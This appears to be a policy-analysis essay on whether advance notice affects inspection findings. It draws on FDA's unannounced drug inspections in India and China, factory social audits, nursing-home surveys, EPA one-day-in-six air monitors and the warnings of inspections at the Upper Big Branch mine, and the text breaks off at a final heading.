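FDA first tried short-notice inspections on a large scale in India. Altaf Lal became head of its India office in mid-2013, soon after the Indian drug company Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to seven felonies related to falsified quality data. Lal proposed making every inspection in India unannounced or short-notice, and FDA agreed in December 2013 (Newsweek, 2019, an extract from journalist Katherine Eban's book *Bottle of Lies*).

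Lal had two problems to solve: fraud by drug companies, and long notice that let companies arrange investigators' travel, which some used to offer favours. Eban's McGraw Center article, *Americans Need Generic Drugs. But Can They Trust Them?*, describes hotel upgrades, golf outings, massages and trips to the Taj Mahal. The FDA responded that it investigates any allegation of misconduct by its staff.

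The initiative ran from January 2014 to August 2015 and cut notice to one business day or less, according to GAO's *FDA Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Its Foreign Inspection Program* (2022). FDA and State Department staff in India took over the hotel bookings and the invitation letters for visas.

Even so, investigators could not count on surprise. Chemjobber (2019), a blog about the chemical industry, quotes Eban's account of two investigators who were due to make an unannounced visit to a plant in northern India on a Monday in January 2014. They went on the Sunday instead because they feared that the plant's managers had heard they were coming.

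Eban calls the end of the initiative inexplicable. FDA told GAO that it didn't extend the initiative because the protocol and evaluation criteria were insufficient and because it needed to analyse the data it had already collected. These are good reasons to redesign a trial, but they don't explain why FDA went back to long notice in the meantime. FDA also doesn't seem to have published the analysis.

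Janet Woodcock, then director of FDA's drug centre, gave a vaguer explanation at a U.S. House hearing in December 2019. She said the India office had run the initiative itself and decided to end it, and that arranging the surprise visits had taken a lot of extra work. FDA kept two parts of the initiative. Plants no longer help arrange investigators' travel, and colleagues brief investigators before they go.

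### How reliable is the 60% figure?

At the same hearing, Representative Greg Walden said that the rate at which investigators in India recommended the most serious grade had risen by almost 60% under the initiative. He also mentioned a plant with a bird infestation and another that had faked its tests for microbes. The 60% figure appears to come from Eban's reporting, which describes similar cases, rather than from an FDA publication.

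Woodcock replied that it "isn't clear" that the surprise visits had uncovered more, and called the evidence anecdotal. This caution is reasonable, because a percentage rise means little without the number of inspections. Suppose investigators recommended the worst grade in 20 of 200 inspections before the initiative and 32 of 200 during it. That is a 60% rise, but if notice made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time.

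The figure also counts investigators' recommendations, which FDA can overrule. FDA's drug centre accepted 73% of such recommendations on foreign inspections in 2019, according to Woodcock's written testimony. If investigators in India began to recommend the worst grade in more borderline cases, final worst grades may have risen by less than 60%.

Other things changed besides notice. Investigators stopped relying on the companies for their travel, and some were briefed about the plant beforehand. Investigators who know more about a plant and don't depend on its managers may write harsher reports, however much notice the plant had. After the Ranbaxy case, investigators may have inspected Indian plants more closely anyway.

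GAO's own example from the initiative has a different weakness. Denigan-Macauley told the hearing that 15 of 16 unannounced inspections had found serious problems, but added that the India office had picked firms it knew to be high-risk. The result shows that the office knew where to look, but not what announced visits to the same 16 firms would have found.

Woodcock also gave a figure that points the other way, saying that investigators based in the United States uncover 90% of the fraud FDA finds abroad. The transcript calls their visits unannounced, probably by mistake, since Woodcock had just told the committee that FDA announces them. These investigators also made about 90% of foreign inspections in fiscal year 2019, so they found fraud about as often per visit as their colleagues in the foreign offices, who gave much less notice. But Woodcock gave the fraud figure offhand, without supporting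 data, and it covers every country, including some where fraud may be rare.

Eban's figure is believable evidence that investigators judged Indian plants more harshly in 2014 and 2015, but how much the shorter notice contributed is unknown.

### When riskier plants get the surprise visits

The India office was not unusual in reserving unannounced inspections for suspect firms. An FDA official told the Senate that unannounced inspections in India and China before the pandemic had focused on for-cause visits, according to JD Supra. This selection can badly distort a comparison of announced and unannounced inspections, as an example with invented numbers shows.

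Suppose FDA inspects 50 risky plants and 150 ordinary ones. The risky plants get the worst grade 40% of the time and the ordinary ones 10% of the time, and notice makes no difference to either. FDA sends most of its surprise visits to the risky plants:

| Type of visit | Risky plants | Ordinary plants | Worst grades | Share with the worst grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 40 | 10 | 16 + 1 = 17 | 34% |
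| Announced | 10 | 140 | 4 + 14 = 18 | 12% |

Surprise visits seem to find serious problems nearly three times as often, although surprise has achieved nothing.

GAO reports that from July 2020 FDA announced all its inspections, including domestic ones, to protect its staff. The share of inspections that got the worst grade was more than twice as high in fiscal year 2021 as in 2019, when domestic inspections were almost always unannounced. The increase is more likely due to the pandemic's shift towards for-cause visits than to notice helping inspectors find serious problems.

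FDA's risk scores would allow a fairer comparison. The agency scores every plant using factors such as the type of drug, earlier inspection results, recalls and the time since the last visit. A researcher could compare announced and surprise visits to plants with similar scores and analyse for-cause visits separately. Local tip-offs may still bias the comparison by leading FDA to make surprise visits to plants whose scores look ordinary. Randomly choosing which visits to announce would also remove that bias.

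### The pilot that began in 2022

Congress set aside $3.5 million of FDA's fiscal year 2021 budget for pilots of unannounced and short-notice inspections abroad, and told the agency to build on the India initiative. The new pilot began in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023, according to Miller's *Medical Products Inspectorates Keynote Address* (2024).

FDA plans a three-phase pilot with about 250 preannounced inspections, for which plants get at least eight weeks' notice, and about 250 that it counts as unannounced, although some of those plants may get up to 72 hours' notice. If the staging that matters most can be done in that time, the pilot will understate what inspectors would find with no notice.

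*The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025) lists what FDA has to evaluate, including the number and type of violations, the costs and benefits, and the barriers to surprise visits. The simplest outcome is how often a visit ends in Official Action Indicated, the worst of FDA's three grades. That grade can lead to a warning letter or an import alert, which can keep the plant's drugs out of the United States.

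The final grade can obscure the effect of notice because it depends partly on what happens after the visit. When an investigator recommends the worst grade, the plant can send FDA a plan to correct the problems, and FDA may then assign a better one. A plant that repairs a fault during eight weeks' notice and a surprised plant that promises to repair it afterwards may therefore both get the middle grade. The investigator's first recommendation and the list of violations would show more of the difference between them.

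### What 500 inspections can detect

The pilot is also small for the question it has to answer. With *n* inspections of each kind and a share *p* that normally get a certain result, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

**2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n).**

About 13% of FDA's drug inspections, foreign and domestic combined, got the worst grade in fiscal year 2019. At that rate, a simple formula gives 8.4 percentage points as the smallest difference that could be reliably detected by comparing 250 announced inspections with 250 unannounced ones. If 13% is the rate for announced visits alone, a fuller calculation raises this to about 9.5 points, so surprise visits would have to produce the worst grade about 22% of the time for the difference to be reliably detected.

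The share of plants with the worst grade differs by country. Woodcock told the House hearing that 83% of plants in India and 90% in China had passed, which leaves 17% and 10% with the worst grade. The table applies the simple formula to each country's share, as if that share held for all 500 inspections.

| Result | Usual rate | Smallest detectable difference | As a proportion of the usual rate |
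|---|---|---|---|
| Worst grade, all FDA drug inspections | 13% | 8.4 points | 65% |
| Worst grade, India | 17% | 9.4 points | 55% |
| Worst grade, China | 10% | 7.5 points | 75% |
| Any deficiency, foreign plants | 64% | 12 points | 19% |

If surprise made the worst grade 60% more common, the size of the rise Walden cited, the share of inspections receiving it would go from 13% to about 21%. The pilot would have a little under a two-in-three chance of detecting that. If surprise made the worst grade only 21% more common, similar to the rise in demerits at Las Vegas restaurants, the pilot would have about a 14% chance of detecting it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that smaller rise, FDA would need about 2,600 announced and 2,600 unannounced inspections, which together equal more than eight years of all its foreign drug inspections at the 2023 rate.

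As the last row of the table shows, the pilot could detect a much smaller proportional change in deficiencies of any kind, because they are common. Counting violations might work even better, especially if FDA separated those that can be fixed quickly from those that take longer, as Makofske did for restaurants.

Even a larger pilot could give misleading results, for two reasons. First, FDA sends two investigators on each unannounced pilot inspection for safety, whereas most foreign inspections used to have one. If the preannounced inspections still have one, the pilot will partly measure the effect of adding a second investigator. Second, unless FDA assigns notice at random, or at least matches plants by risk, the pilot will have the same selection problem as the older records.

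### No results so far

By May 2024, FDA had started 110 unannounced and 32 preannounced pilot inspections, according to GAO's *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024). With these sample sizes, about 38% of unannounced inspections would need to receive the worst grade, compared with 13% of preannounced ones, for the pilot to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

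Progress has since slowed. Sweeney said the pilot was about 61% complete in October 2025, and Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA official*, reported about 62% the following March, a difference of about five inspections. Even at the average pace of the first three and a half years, the remaining inspections would take until the middle of 2028.

FDA does not appear to have published any comparison of what announced and unannounced inspections found. It finished an internal evaluation of the first phase in India in April 2023, but the lessons GAO relays from it are about logistics. DCAT's *In the Spotlight* mentions that some people call the pilot's results mixed, which is hard to assess without published figures. In October 2025, Sweeney still described the evaluation as in progress.

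### The expansion of 2025

FDA expanded surprise visits abroad in May 2025 without waiting for the evaluation. The expansion covered foods as well as medicines and other medical products. *FDA: more unannounced Inspections also outside the US* reports that Martin Makary, FDA's commissioner at the time, complained that foreign companies had "enjoyed a double standard". His argument is about fairness and doesn't depend on what the pilot finds. If American plants have to be ready every day, foreign competitors selling the same drugs arguably should be too. But this argument doesn't show whether surprise visits abroad are worth their cost, or whether giving American plants notice would work as well.

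The first figures look dramatic. Miller and Zeta report that the unannounced share of visits by FDA's India office rose from 47% in fiscal year 2025 to 87% in the part of fiscal year 2026 they cover. Multiplying the shares by the total number of visits gives a different picture:

| Office and fiscal year | All visits | Unannounced (approx.) | Announced (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2025 | 139 | 65 | 74 |
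| India, 2026 (part-year) | 76 | 66 | 10 |
| China, 2025 | 192 | 36 | 156 |
| China, 2026 (part-year) | 114 | 70 | 44 |

In India, the share of visits that were a surprise rose because announced visits fell from about 74 to about 10, while the number of surprise visits hardly changed. In China, surprise visits nearly doubled and announced ones fell by more than two-thirds.

If the 2026 figures covered only ten months, for example, the India office would be on course for about 79 surprise visits and 12 announced ones over the full year. Surprise visits would be up modestly from 2025, but total visits would still be down by about a third.

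After fiscal year 2026 ended, an FDA official said that the agency had made more unannounced drug inspections in India and China than the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*. Partway through the year, the agency's India and China offices had already made about 136 unannounced inspections, compared with about 102 in all of 2025. Nearly all of that increase came from China.

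Whether plants in India now face closer scrutiny depends on how much the missing announced visits would have found. Inspecting fewer plants matters little if notice lets them hide most of their problems, but it is a real loss if announced visits find nearly as much as unannounced ones, as the Danish trial suggests they may in hospitals. The pilot should help to answer this, but the expansion could make the pilot harder to finish, because FDA still needed more than 200 preannounced inspections in May 2024 and its India office now makes very few. Investigators from the United States could still do them, and Miller and Zeta's figures would not show this because they cover only the foreign offices.

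### What surprise costs abroad

One reason FDA gives for announcing foreign inspections is to make sure that the plants are operating. An investigator who finds an American plant closed can drive home, but one sent to India may have flown for 14 hours, and FDA usually schedules several foreign inspections back to back in a three-week trip.

Errors in FDA's list of foreign plants have made wasted trips more likely. In July 2016 the list contained 965 foreign plants that FDA had never inspected. Over the next three years FDA removed 359 of these, or 37%, because they had gone out of business, did not supply the United States or had registered by mistake. Woodcock told the House hearing that some firms register only to advertise that they are registered.

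The pilot suggests that better planning can keep this problem small. In its first phase in India, investigators arrived at one plant that had gone out of business and another that said it was not ready for an inspection. Each time, they inspected a different plant without notice the next day. Twice they found another country's regulator already on site, and both inspections went ahead.

Staffing is a larger drawback of surprise inspections. GAO reports that FDA expects an investigator who works only on foreign inspections to make 16 to 18 a year. Two such investigators can make about 34 visits if they travel separately but only 17 if they always go together. If surprise inspections require pairs, the same staff can reach only half as many plants, even before counting wasted trips. A second investigator may find things the first would miss, but FDA could get that benefit without surprise by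 sending pairs on announced visits.

FDA officials told GAO that travel restrictions, a new visa process and new laws on espionage and national security had slowed the pilot in China. Investigators copy company records and take them out of the country, so broad security laws might worry applicants for the job. In June 2024, seven of the nine posts for drug investigators in FDA's China office were vacant, as were four of the seven in India.

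FDA has usually relied on the plant to provide an interpreter, which can undo some of the benefit of arriving unannounced. A plant with an hour's notice may have nobody suitable, and if it does, the investigator has to trust an employee of the firm to translate workers' answers and company records. FDA has designed a separate pilot that would use State Department interpreters in mainland China, but by May 2024 it had postponed the start until after fiscal year 2024 to concentrate on unannounced inspections.

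A plant can also refuse to let an investigator in. Under a 2012 law, FDA can treat all drugs from a foreign plant as adulterated if the plant delays or refuses an inspection. This strongly deters companies that sell mainly to Americans, but only weakly deters those that could sell elsewhere. Of the 965 uninspected plants, 52 refused an inspection.

Surprise inspections are easier for investigators who live in India or China, because they don't need months to arrange a visa and can stay longer if they find something. But FDA has only 16 posts for them and expects each investigator to make about 15 inspections a year. If every post were filled and investigators always worked in pairs, they could make about 120 surprise visits a year, or one every nine years for each of the 1,079 plants subject to inspection in the two countries in January 2024. Staff on temporary assignment and investigators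 from the United States can shorten that interval, and FDA plans to hire about 45 more investigators. Until it does, a plant in either country that ignores the rules runs little risk of a surprise visit in any given year.

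## Does notice change what auditors find in supplier factories?

In records of nearly 17,000 social audits, auditors who arrived unannounced found only about 3% more violations than those who gave several weeks' notice, a difference that chance could explain. This is hard to reconcile with workers' accounts of factories hiding teenagers and handing out masks for the day of the audit. Part of the explanation may be that factories can mislead auditors in several ways that need no notice.

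### How a brand arranges an audit

A clothing brand can't enforce labour law in a foreign factory, so it usually makes the factory agree to a code of conduct and sends auditors to check. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) found that brands nearly always chose which factories to audit, but that the factory or an intermediary paid for 56% of the audits. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) cites an analysis of one large supplier to 70 brands, in which the brand made the factory pay in nearly half the cases and an audit cost between $645 and $3,700.

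Audits last only one or two days even at the largest production sites, according to *Written Testimony of Scott Nova* (2024). In that time, auditors have to check safety, wages, working hours and much else, and the teams that Short and colleagues studied averaged fewer than two people. A former brand representative told Human Rights Watch that auditors probably see only what managers bring them.

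The industry calls an audit semi-announced if the factory knows only a window of time in which to expect it. In *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers*, a report for a campaign group, Canning (2025) says that announced and semi-announced audits are still common. Only 22% of the audits in Short and colleagues' data from 2004 to 2009 were unannounced.

A factory that fails an audit can lose orders, so it has much more reason to stage compliance than the hospitals in the Danish trial, which faced no penalty for a bad result.

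### What workers and auditors describe

Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021) collects workers' accounts from nearly 20 garment factories and spinning mills in India, Malaysia and Myanmar. At almost every site in India and Myanmar, workers said that managers hid young workers or sent them away during audits. Many were teenagers old enough for some jobs, but not for the hours or shifts their employers gave them. They waited in dormitories, bathrooms, a pump room and a cellar for ten minutes to eight hours. At one factory in Myanmar, those who lived too far away to go home sheltered under container trucks in the street.

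Workers also described temporary compliance. One in Myanmar had to wear a mask against down feathers only when auditors were due, and another said her factory stocked soap and medicine only for audits.

Three manufacturing groups in India and one factory each in Myanmar and Malaysia denied deceiving auditors. Buyers then commissioned new audits, and those in Myanmar found no current workers under 18. But one company said that part of a factory had "probably" employed casual workers as young as 15 before its audit. The factories may have stopped employing teenagers by the time of the new audits, or hidden them again.

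Human Rights Watch interviewed 20 current and former auditors, most of whom had done the job for over a decade. One described consultants who prepare factories by altering records, coaching workers and unlocking doors for the day of the audit. Another got around rehearsed answers by asking workers who denied doing overtime whether they had visited the pagoda on Sunday. Human Rights Watch concludes that announced and semi-announced audits increase the risk of coaching and false records.

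These accounts are good evidence that staging happens, but they can't show how often. Transparentem looks for abuses, and it warns against assuming that every factory in a country behaves like the ones it investigated. Its investigators met workers away from the factory and without their employers' knowledge, which should have made it easier for workers to speak freely. But the investigators had no standard questions about audits, and many interviews didn't cover them. The auditors who spoke to Human Rights Watch may also have been more critical of their industry than other auditors are.

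Broader figures on falsification and coaching don't separate announced audits from unannounced ones. Transparentem cites a 2020 study by Sarosh Kuruvilla, a professor at Cornell University, which found that 45% of more than 40,000 audits were based on unreliable or falsified information. In a 2018 survey of 203 auditors, 40% said they had met workers who seemed to have been coached. The share of audits with coaching could be much lower, because the 40% counts any auditor who had ever met such workers.

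### Which tactics depend on a warning

The tactics that workers described differ greatly in how much warning they need. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Tactic | Warning the factory needs |
|---|---|
| Telling day labourers to stay away that week | Days |
| Holding a meeting to rehearse workers' answers | About a day |
| Handing out masks and stocking the bathrooms with soap | An hour or so |
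| Sending young workers out of the back door | Minutes |
| Putting young workers on night shifts because auditors come by day | None |
| Keeping two sets of time records | None |
| Changing a teenager's age on identity documents | None |

An unannounced audit would prevent the first two and make the next two harder. It would not prevent the use of false documents, because the factory keeps those ready all year. One Indian manufacturer had two sets of time records, which had hidden workers' hours from earlier auditors. The manufacturer said the second set was a safeguard against technical errors.

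If auditors always come during the day, a factory can hide violations on the night shift without knowing the audit date. Transparentem therefore recommends unannounced audits at night and at weekends, when auditors are more likely to find forced overtime or illegal work by teenagers.

### Nearly 17,000 audits

Short and colleagues obtained their records from one of the world's largest social auditing companies. The data cover 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, with about 70% of the audits in China. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations.

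The researchers mainly studied how auditors affect the results, and they included notice only as something to adjust for. Their method still suits the question of notice, because they compare each factory with itself, as Makofske did with restaurants. They also adjust for who paid for the audit, the number of auditors, whether the visit was a follow-up and how many times the company had audited the factory before.

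| Audits included | Number of audits | Extra violations when unannounced | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16,795 | 3% | 1% fewer to 7% more |
| All except each factory's first | 9,266 | 8% | 2% to 14% more |

The main result is not statistically significant, but the study was large enough that its confidence interval excludes any effect close to the 21% that Makofske found in Las Vegas restaurants, which had far less time to prepare.

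The effect was larger, and significant, when the researchers left out each factory's first audit. They did this because some first audits may have been preliminary checks on factories that the brand had not yet hired. The effect may also have been larger because factories learn from their first audit what auditors look for and can use the next warning better. The average number of violations fell from 9.1 at the first audit to 5.0 at the fourth, and some of that fall could be due to factories getting better at staging rather than fixing problems.

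The 8% may also be partly luck. Most other versions of the analysis gave about 3%, and one in the appendix gave 6%. Short and colleagues did not test whether notice matters more as factories gain experience.

The figures also don't show how brands decided which audits to announce. If brands reserved unannounced audits for factories with recent complaints, as the FDA often did with suspect drug plants, the figures overstate the effect of surprise. If brands used them mainly to check on factories that had promised to improve, the figures understate it.

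The total number of violations can also hide the changes that matter most. The checklist has 28 items on health and safety alone, including unmarked aisles and several items about toilets, and each counts as much as a child-labour violation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that auditors find one child-labour violation at 2% of announced audits and at 10% of unannounced ones. Unannounced audits would then find child labour five times as often, but their average total would be only 0.08 violations higher, or about 1%. Short and colleagues report the effect of notice only on the total, so their results are compatible with a large effect on the child-labour violations found and almost none on those involving toilets.

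Their data also have only two categories of notice, so they give no separate result for semi-announced audits. WikiRate, a site that collects data on companies, checks whether brands publish the percentages of their audits that are announced, semi-announced and unannounced. Those percentages would show how much notice brands give, but not whether it changes what auditors find. An auditing company could test that by recording the notice given for each audit alongside the violations found, preferably after choosing at random which factories to warn.

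### Who pays, who visits and what reaches the report

An audit can also turn up few violations because of who conducts it or who pays for it. In the study by Short and colleagues, auditors found 8% fewer violations when the factory or an intermediary paid, and 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. Teams found 0.14 more violations for each additional training course their best-trained member had taken. On the main estimate, who paid for the audit mattered more than whether the factory knew the date.

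Audits paid for by the brand were also more likely to be unannounced. The correlation between payment and notice implies that about 31% of them were, compared with about 15% of other audits. Anyone comparing the raw totals could therefore mistake the effect of payment for the effect of surprise. Short and colleagues adjusted for payment, but a brand reviewing its own audit reports might not.

Some violations that auditors find never reach the report. An auditor in Myanmar told Human Rights Watch that a supervisor had cut their report on a Japanese brand's supplier from more than 20 findings to nine because the brand wanted the factory to pass. If supervisors cut reports like this, a surprise visit could reveal more problems without changing the written result, so a study of audit records could understate how much notice affects what auditors find.

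### What US customs asks of importers

US law bans the import of goods made with forced labour. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) can hold a shipment when information "reasonably but not conclusively" points to forced labour, and the importer then has to prove otherwise or send the goods to another country. The importer can offer an audit of the factory as evidence.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) encourages unannounced audits. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Information and Resources on Withhold Release Orders (WROs)* reproduces a list of questions for importers to consider if they want to show reasonable care. One is whether they have a reliable procedure for a third party to carry out "periodic, unannounced audits" of the supply chain. This guidance is much weaker than the legal ban on advance notice of inspections at American workplaces.

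CBP gives similar advice to companies that want it to change an order against their goods. According to Crowell & Moring's *CBP Issues First Comprehensive Guide to Modifying a Withhold Release Order (WRO)*, the agency recommends unannounced visits alongside document reviews and interviews with the workers most at risk, such as migrants. It also warns that "no single audit can serve as a definitive assessment" of workplace conditions.

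The law firm Miller & Chevalier describes a case in which CBP rejected a clothing importer's third-party audit of a Chinese factory as insufficient, partly because the auditors had interviewed only 10 of the 49 workers. If three of the 49 had been working under coercion, a random sample of ten would have missed all three about half the time, whether or not the factory had advance notice.

### Fear and false records

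The main objection to relying on surprise is that auditors still depend on what workers are willing to say and what the records show. Workers in all three countries told Transparentem they feared their factory would lose business if an audit went badly, and some also feared their supervisors. A worker who thinks an honest answer will lead to everyone losing their jobs has the same reason to lie whether or not the audit was announced. Canning argues that in two disputes over pay in Thailand, auditors and other investigators looked for reasons to dismiss workers' testimony despite widespread intimidation.

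Some of the deception takes place long before an audit, and in another country. Bangladeshi migrants to Malaysia said recruitment agents had filmed them denying they had paid any fees. One had already paid an agent 140,000 taka, or about $1,650. The agents threatened to cancel the flight of anyone who refused. The Malaysian employer had asked for evidence that workers had paid nothing, and it could show the same video to any auditor, whether or not the audit was announced.

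In other cases the people who know about the abuse have left. An auditor told Human Rights Watch they had heard that managers in Indonesia ended pregnant workers' contracts, but could not confirm it because the women had already left. The Clean Clothes Campaign describes a supplier where more than 25 audits in 2015 missed abuses that included firing pregnant workers. The Worker Rights Consortium, a labour-rights group, found these abuses a year later.

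Sexual harassment is another abuse that auditors rarely record. In Bangladesh, 30% of workers surveyed by the auditing firm ELEVATE had experienced or witnessed it. The firm's audits over the same period reported inhumane treatment, a category that includes harassment, in only 0.18% of cases. The two figures are not directly comparable, because only the first is a share of workers. But if nearly a third of workers have experienced or witnessed harassment, most large factories probably have some, and the audits must be missing nearly all of it.

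How auditors interview workers may matter more here than when they arrive. After one of Transparentem's investigations, two sets of buyers separately audited the same site, which had between 1,500 and 2,000 workers. One team interviewed 135 workers in four hours and found no major problems that needed immediate action. The other interviewed 210 over two and a half days, with individual interviews averaging 30 minutes, and found several major problems. To interview 135 workers individually for 30 minutes each, the first team would have needed about 17 interviewers working at once. The teams differed in other ways, and Transparentem doesn't record how much notice either gave, so the extra time may not fully explain the different findings.

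Interviews away from the factory give workers more privacy, but they cost more and take longer. In a 2020 survey of 250 fashion brands, only 10% reported including them in their audits.

Surprise still has some use. A factory can't profit from teenagers' work if it hides them in a cellar every day, so hiding them is practical only if managers know roughly when auditors will come. False time records can easily be kept up all year. Unannounced audits should therefore work best for things an auditor can see, such as locked exits, missing masks and children at the machines, and worst for unpaid wages, recruitment fees and harassment.

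Passports fall somewhere in between. The Guardian reported in 2018 that Top Glove, a Malaysian company and the world's largest maker of rubber gloves, gave migrant workers the keys to their passport lockers only temporarily, to deceive auditors. Top Glove denied withholding passports. A surprise visit might have found workers without their keys, but an auditor would still have needed someone to explain that this was normal. Transparentem notes that 28 social audits in two years had failed to resolve the problem.

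U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began blocking Top Glove's gloves in July 2020. The company then hired a consultancy, Impactt, to check its progress every three months and run a confidential helpline for workers. By April 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Labor, Impactt had confirmed that Top Glove had repaid more than $36 million in recruitment fees to 12,676 current and former workers. CBP let imports resume in September 2021.

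## Can an inspection date be kept secret?

A firm may anticipate an inspection even if the agency gives no notice. The manager may predict the visit from the time since the last one, a guard may phone from the gate when the inspector arrives, or a hotel booking may reveal that the inspector is coming. The firm then gets some of the benefit of notice, although the agency records the visit as unannounced.

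### Counting the months

US nursing homes can roughly predict their surveys, because the law limits the time between surveys to 15 months and sets a 12-month average. GAO warned in 1998 that homes could use this to mask problems. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency responsible for the surveys, then told states not to survey a home in the same month as the previous year, and to start at least 10% of surveys at night, on weekends or early in the morning.

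GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2005) counted an inspection as predictable if it took place within 15 days of the anniversary of the last one. By that measure, the predictable share rose from 13% in 2002 to 14.5% in 2005, with increases in 29 states. In 2003, GAO had called about a third of inspections predictable, apparently using a broader definition.

The 14.5% is weak evidence that surveys were predictable, because about 17% would fall that close to the anniversary by chance if states spread their surveys evenly between months 9 and 15. The measure can also miss predictable surveys. A state that surveyed every home exactly 14 months after its last survey would score zero even though every home would know the date.

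But the figure does suggest that many states ignored the instruction to change the month. If they had followed it and otherwise spread their surveys evenly, only about 5% would have fallen so near the anniversary. In some states more than half did, far too many to be explained by chance.

A better test is whether homes behave as if they can guess the date. Gandhi and colleagues used daily payroll records from 2017 to 2019, when about three-quarters of inspections came 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. They combined staffing and measures of care, such as how few residents received antipsychotic drugs, into a single index of effort.

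Homes kept their effort fairly high for about 20 weeks after an inspection, while inspectors might return to check corrections. Effort was lowest between weeks 21 and 30, when a visit was very unlikely, and then climbed as the next inspection approached. Homes in states with shorter gaps between inspections increased their effort sooner, which suggests that they were anticipating the next inspection.

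The increase in effort was modest, at roughly 0.15 standard deviations. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that an increase of one standard deviation reduces deaths by 5.4%, so this one would reduce them by a little under 1%. That still matters in an industry with more than a million residents.

Regular timing helps a firm less if inspections are rare. Gandhi and colleagues found that the time since the last visit also helps predict the next one for mines, New York restaurants and drug plants. But a drug plant's chance of a visit peaks at only about 2% a month, compared with over 40% for a nursing home. A plant manager who knows an inspection is due still has little idea which month it will come.

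### Knowing the season but not the day

Nursing homes seem to know roughly when inspectors will come, but not the exact day. Gandhi and colleagues obtained inspection start dates through a freedom of information request and found that staffing jumped on the first day of an inspection but did not rise in the days before.

*Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* only seems to contradict this, because the inspection date it uses is the last day of the inspection. Staff hours began to rise about ten days before that date, peaked at 5.9% above normal the day before it, and fell to slightly below normal the day after. Inspections last about five days on average, so inspectors were already in many of the homes when staffing rose. Gandhi and colleagues got the same misleading rise when they used end dates.

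The start dates may not be fully reliable either. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* cites a CMS official who said that some inspections begin later than reported. If a home brought in extra staff between the reported and actual start dates, it would wrongly appear to have responded to the inspectors' arrival.

An average can also hide a few tip-offs. If one home in twenty learned the date and raised staffing beforehand by as much as homes do during a visit, average staffing before inspections would rise by only a twentieth of the jump on the day. The Center for Medicare Advocacy, a patients' group, cites repeated anecdotal reports of homes moving in staff and supplies before surveyors arrive. The payroll data make it unlikely that this is common, but they don't rule it out.

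### Air monitors with a public timetable

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses air-pollution monitors to check whether US counties meet limits on fine particles. To save money, many of these monitors run only one day in six, on dates that the EPA publishes before the year begins. Factories in a county that fails to meet the limits face stricter rules, and the local government can lose federal money for roads.

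*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to estimate pollution at 1,193 monitoring sites on the other five days of each six-day cycle. The satellite measures particles in the whole column of air above a site, so its readings are only a rough guide to the air people breathe. But an error in the readings would bias the comparison only if it followed the same six-day cycle.

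The air contained 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7% in counties where pollution had exceeded the annual limit the month before, and Zou found no gap where it had been far below the limit.

Two further checks make the timetable the most likely cause. Zou found no six-day pattern around monitors that ran every day. When one-day-in-six monitors closed, the gap around them disappeared, because pollution rose on the days they would have run and hardly changed on the others. Polluters had therefore been cutting emissions on monitored days, which is temporary compliance, instead of moving them to other days.

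Local governments may have contributed to the gap. Many issue warnings when air pollution is high, asking residents to drive less and save energy, and they were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. Zou estimates that the monitoring schedule influenced about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so the warnings can explain only a small part of the gap.

Random dates would be hard to keep secret here because the EPA would have to hide them from some of the people who operate the monitors. Most of these monitors use filters that someone has to collect and send to a laboratory. Local agencies do much of this work, and their own governments suffer if the county fails.

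Measuring every day removes the need for secrecy, but costs about $41,000 a year per site instead of $21,000. Switching the roughly 600 sites on the six-day schedule would add about $12 million a year. Measuring every third day would cost less and may work nearly as well, since the gap at sites on that schedule was under 0.3% and not statistically significant.

### The warnings at Upper Big Branch

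An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Federal law bans advance notice of mine inspections, but the Mine Safety and Health Administration concluded in its 2011 report that the mine's operator, a subsidiary of Massey Energy, regularly warned crews underground when the agency's inspectors arrived. Guards at the gate gave the warning over the radio, and others passed it on.

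The warnings worked because an inspector may need a long time to get from the surface to where miners are cutting coal. In that time, a crew can redirect fresh air towards the area, spread crushed limestone over explosive coal dust or switch off a machine. The company did not need to know the date in advance, and every agency would class such a visit as unannounced.

In 2011 a jury convicted Hughie Elbert Stover, Massey's head of security at the mine, of lying to investigators and trying to have documents destroyed. Stover had told them that company policy forbade guards to warn of inspections, but he had trained guards to give those warnings. He received three years in prison. Gary May, a superintendent at the mine, pleaded guilty in 2012 to a conspiracy that included warning of inspections, and received 21 months. Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, received a year in prison after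 a jury convicted him in 2015 of conspiring to violate mine-safety standards.

Giving advance notice carried a maximum of six months in prison, so the longer sentences depended on other charges. A small penalty may do little to deter a mine that loses money whenever it stops production.

The case can't show how common such warnings are, or that the mine would have been safe without them. Investigators traced the explosion to methane and to coal dust that the company had allowed to build up. But inspectors were less likely to see the mine's usual condition if crews knew they were coming.

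### Travel, escorts and neighbours

An inspector who travels abroad has to tell more people about the trip. Someone has to support the visa application, book the hotel and arrange a driver and an interpreter, and any of the people involved may know someone at the plant. Even during FDA's India initiative, two investigators went a day early because they feared a leak.

A fixed itinerary can also reveal later visits. GAO lists inflexible travel schedules among the difficulties of foreign drug inspections, and noted in 2022 that FDA had no pilot program to address them. If an investigator spends three weeks in a region visiting one plant after another, a manager who hears about the first visit may be able to guess the next.

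Even when the date stays secret, staff may have time to hide things after the inspector arrives. A large plant may ask visitors to sign in, put on protective clothing and wait for an escort. Businesses in a shared building can also warn each other, as neighbouring restaurants in Las Vegas did.

### Varying the interval

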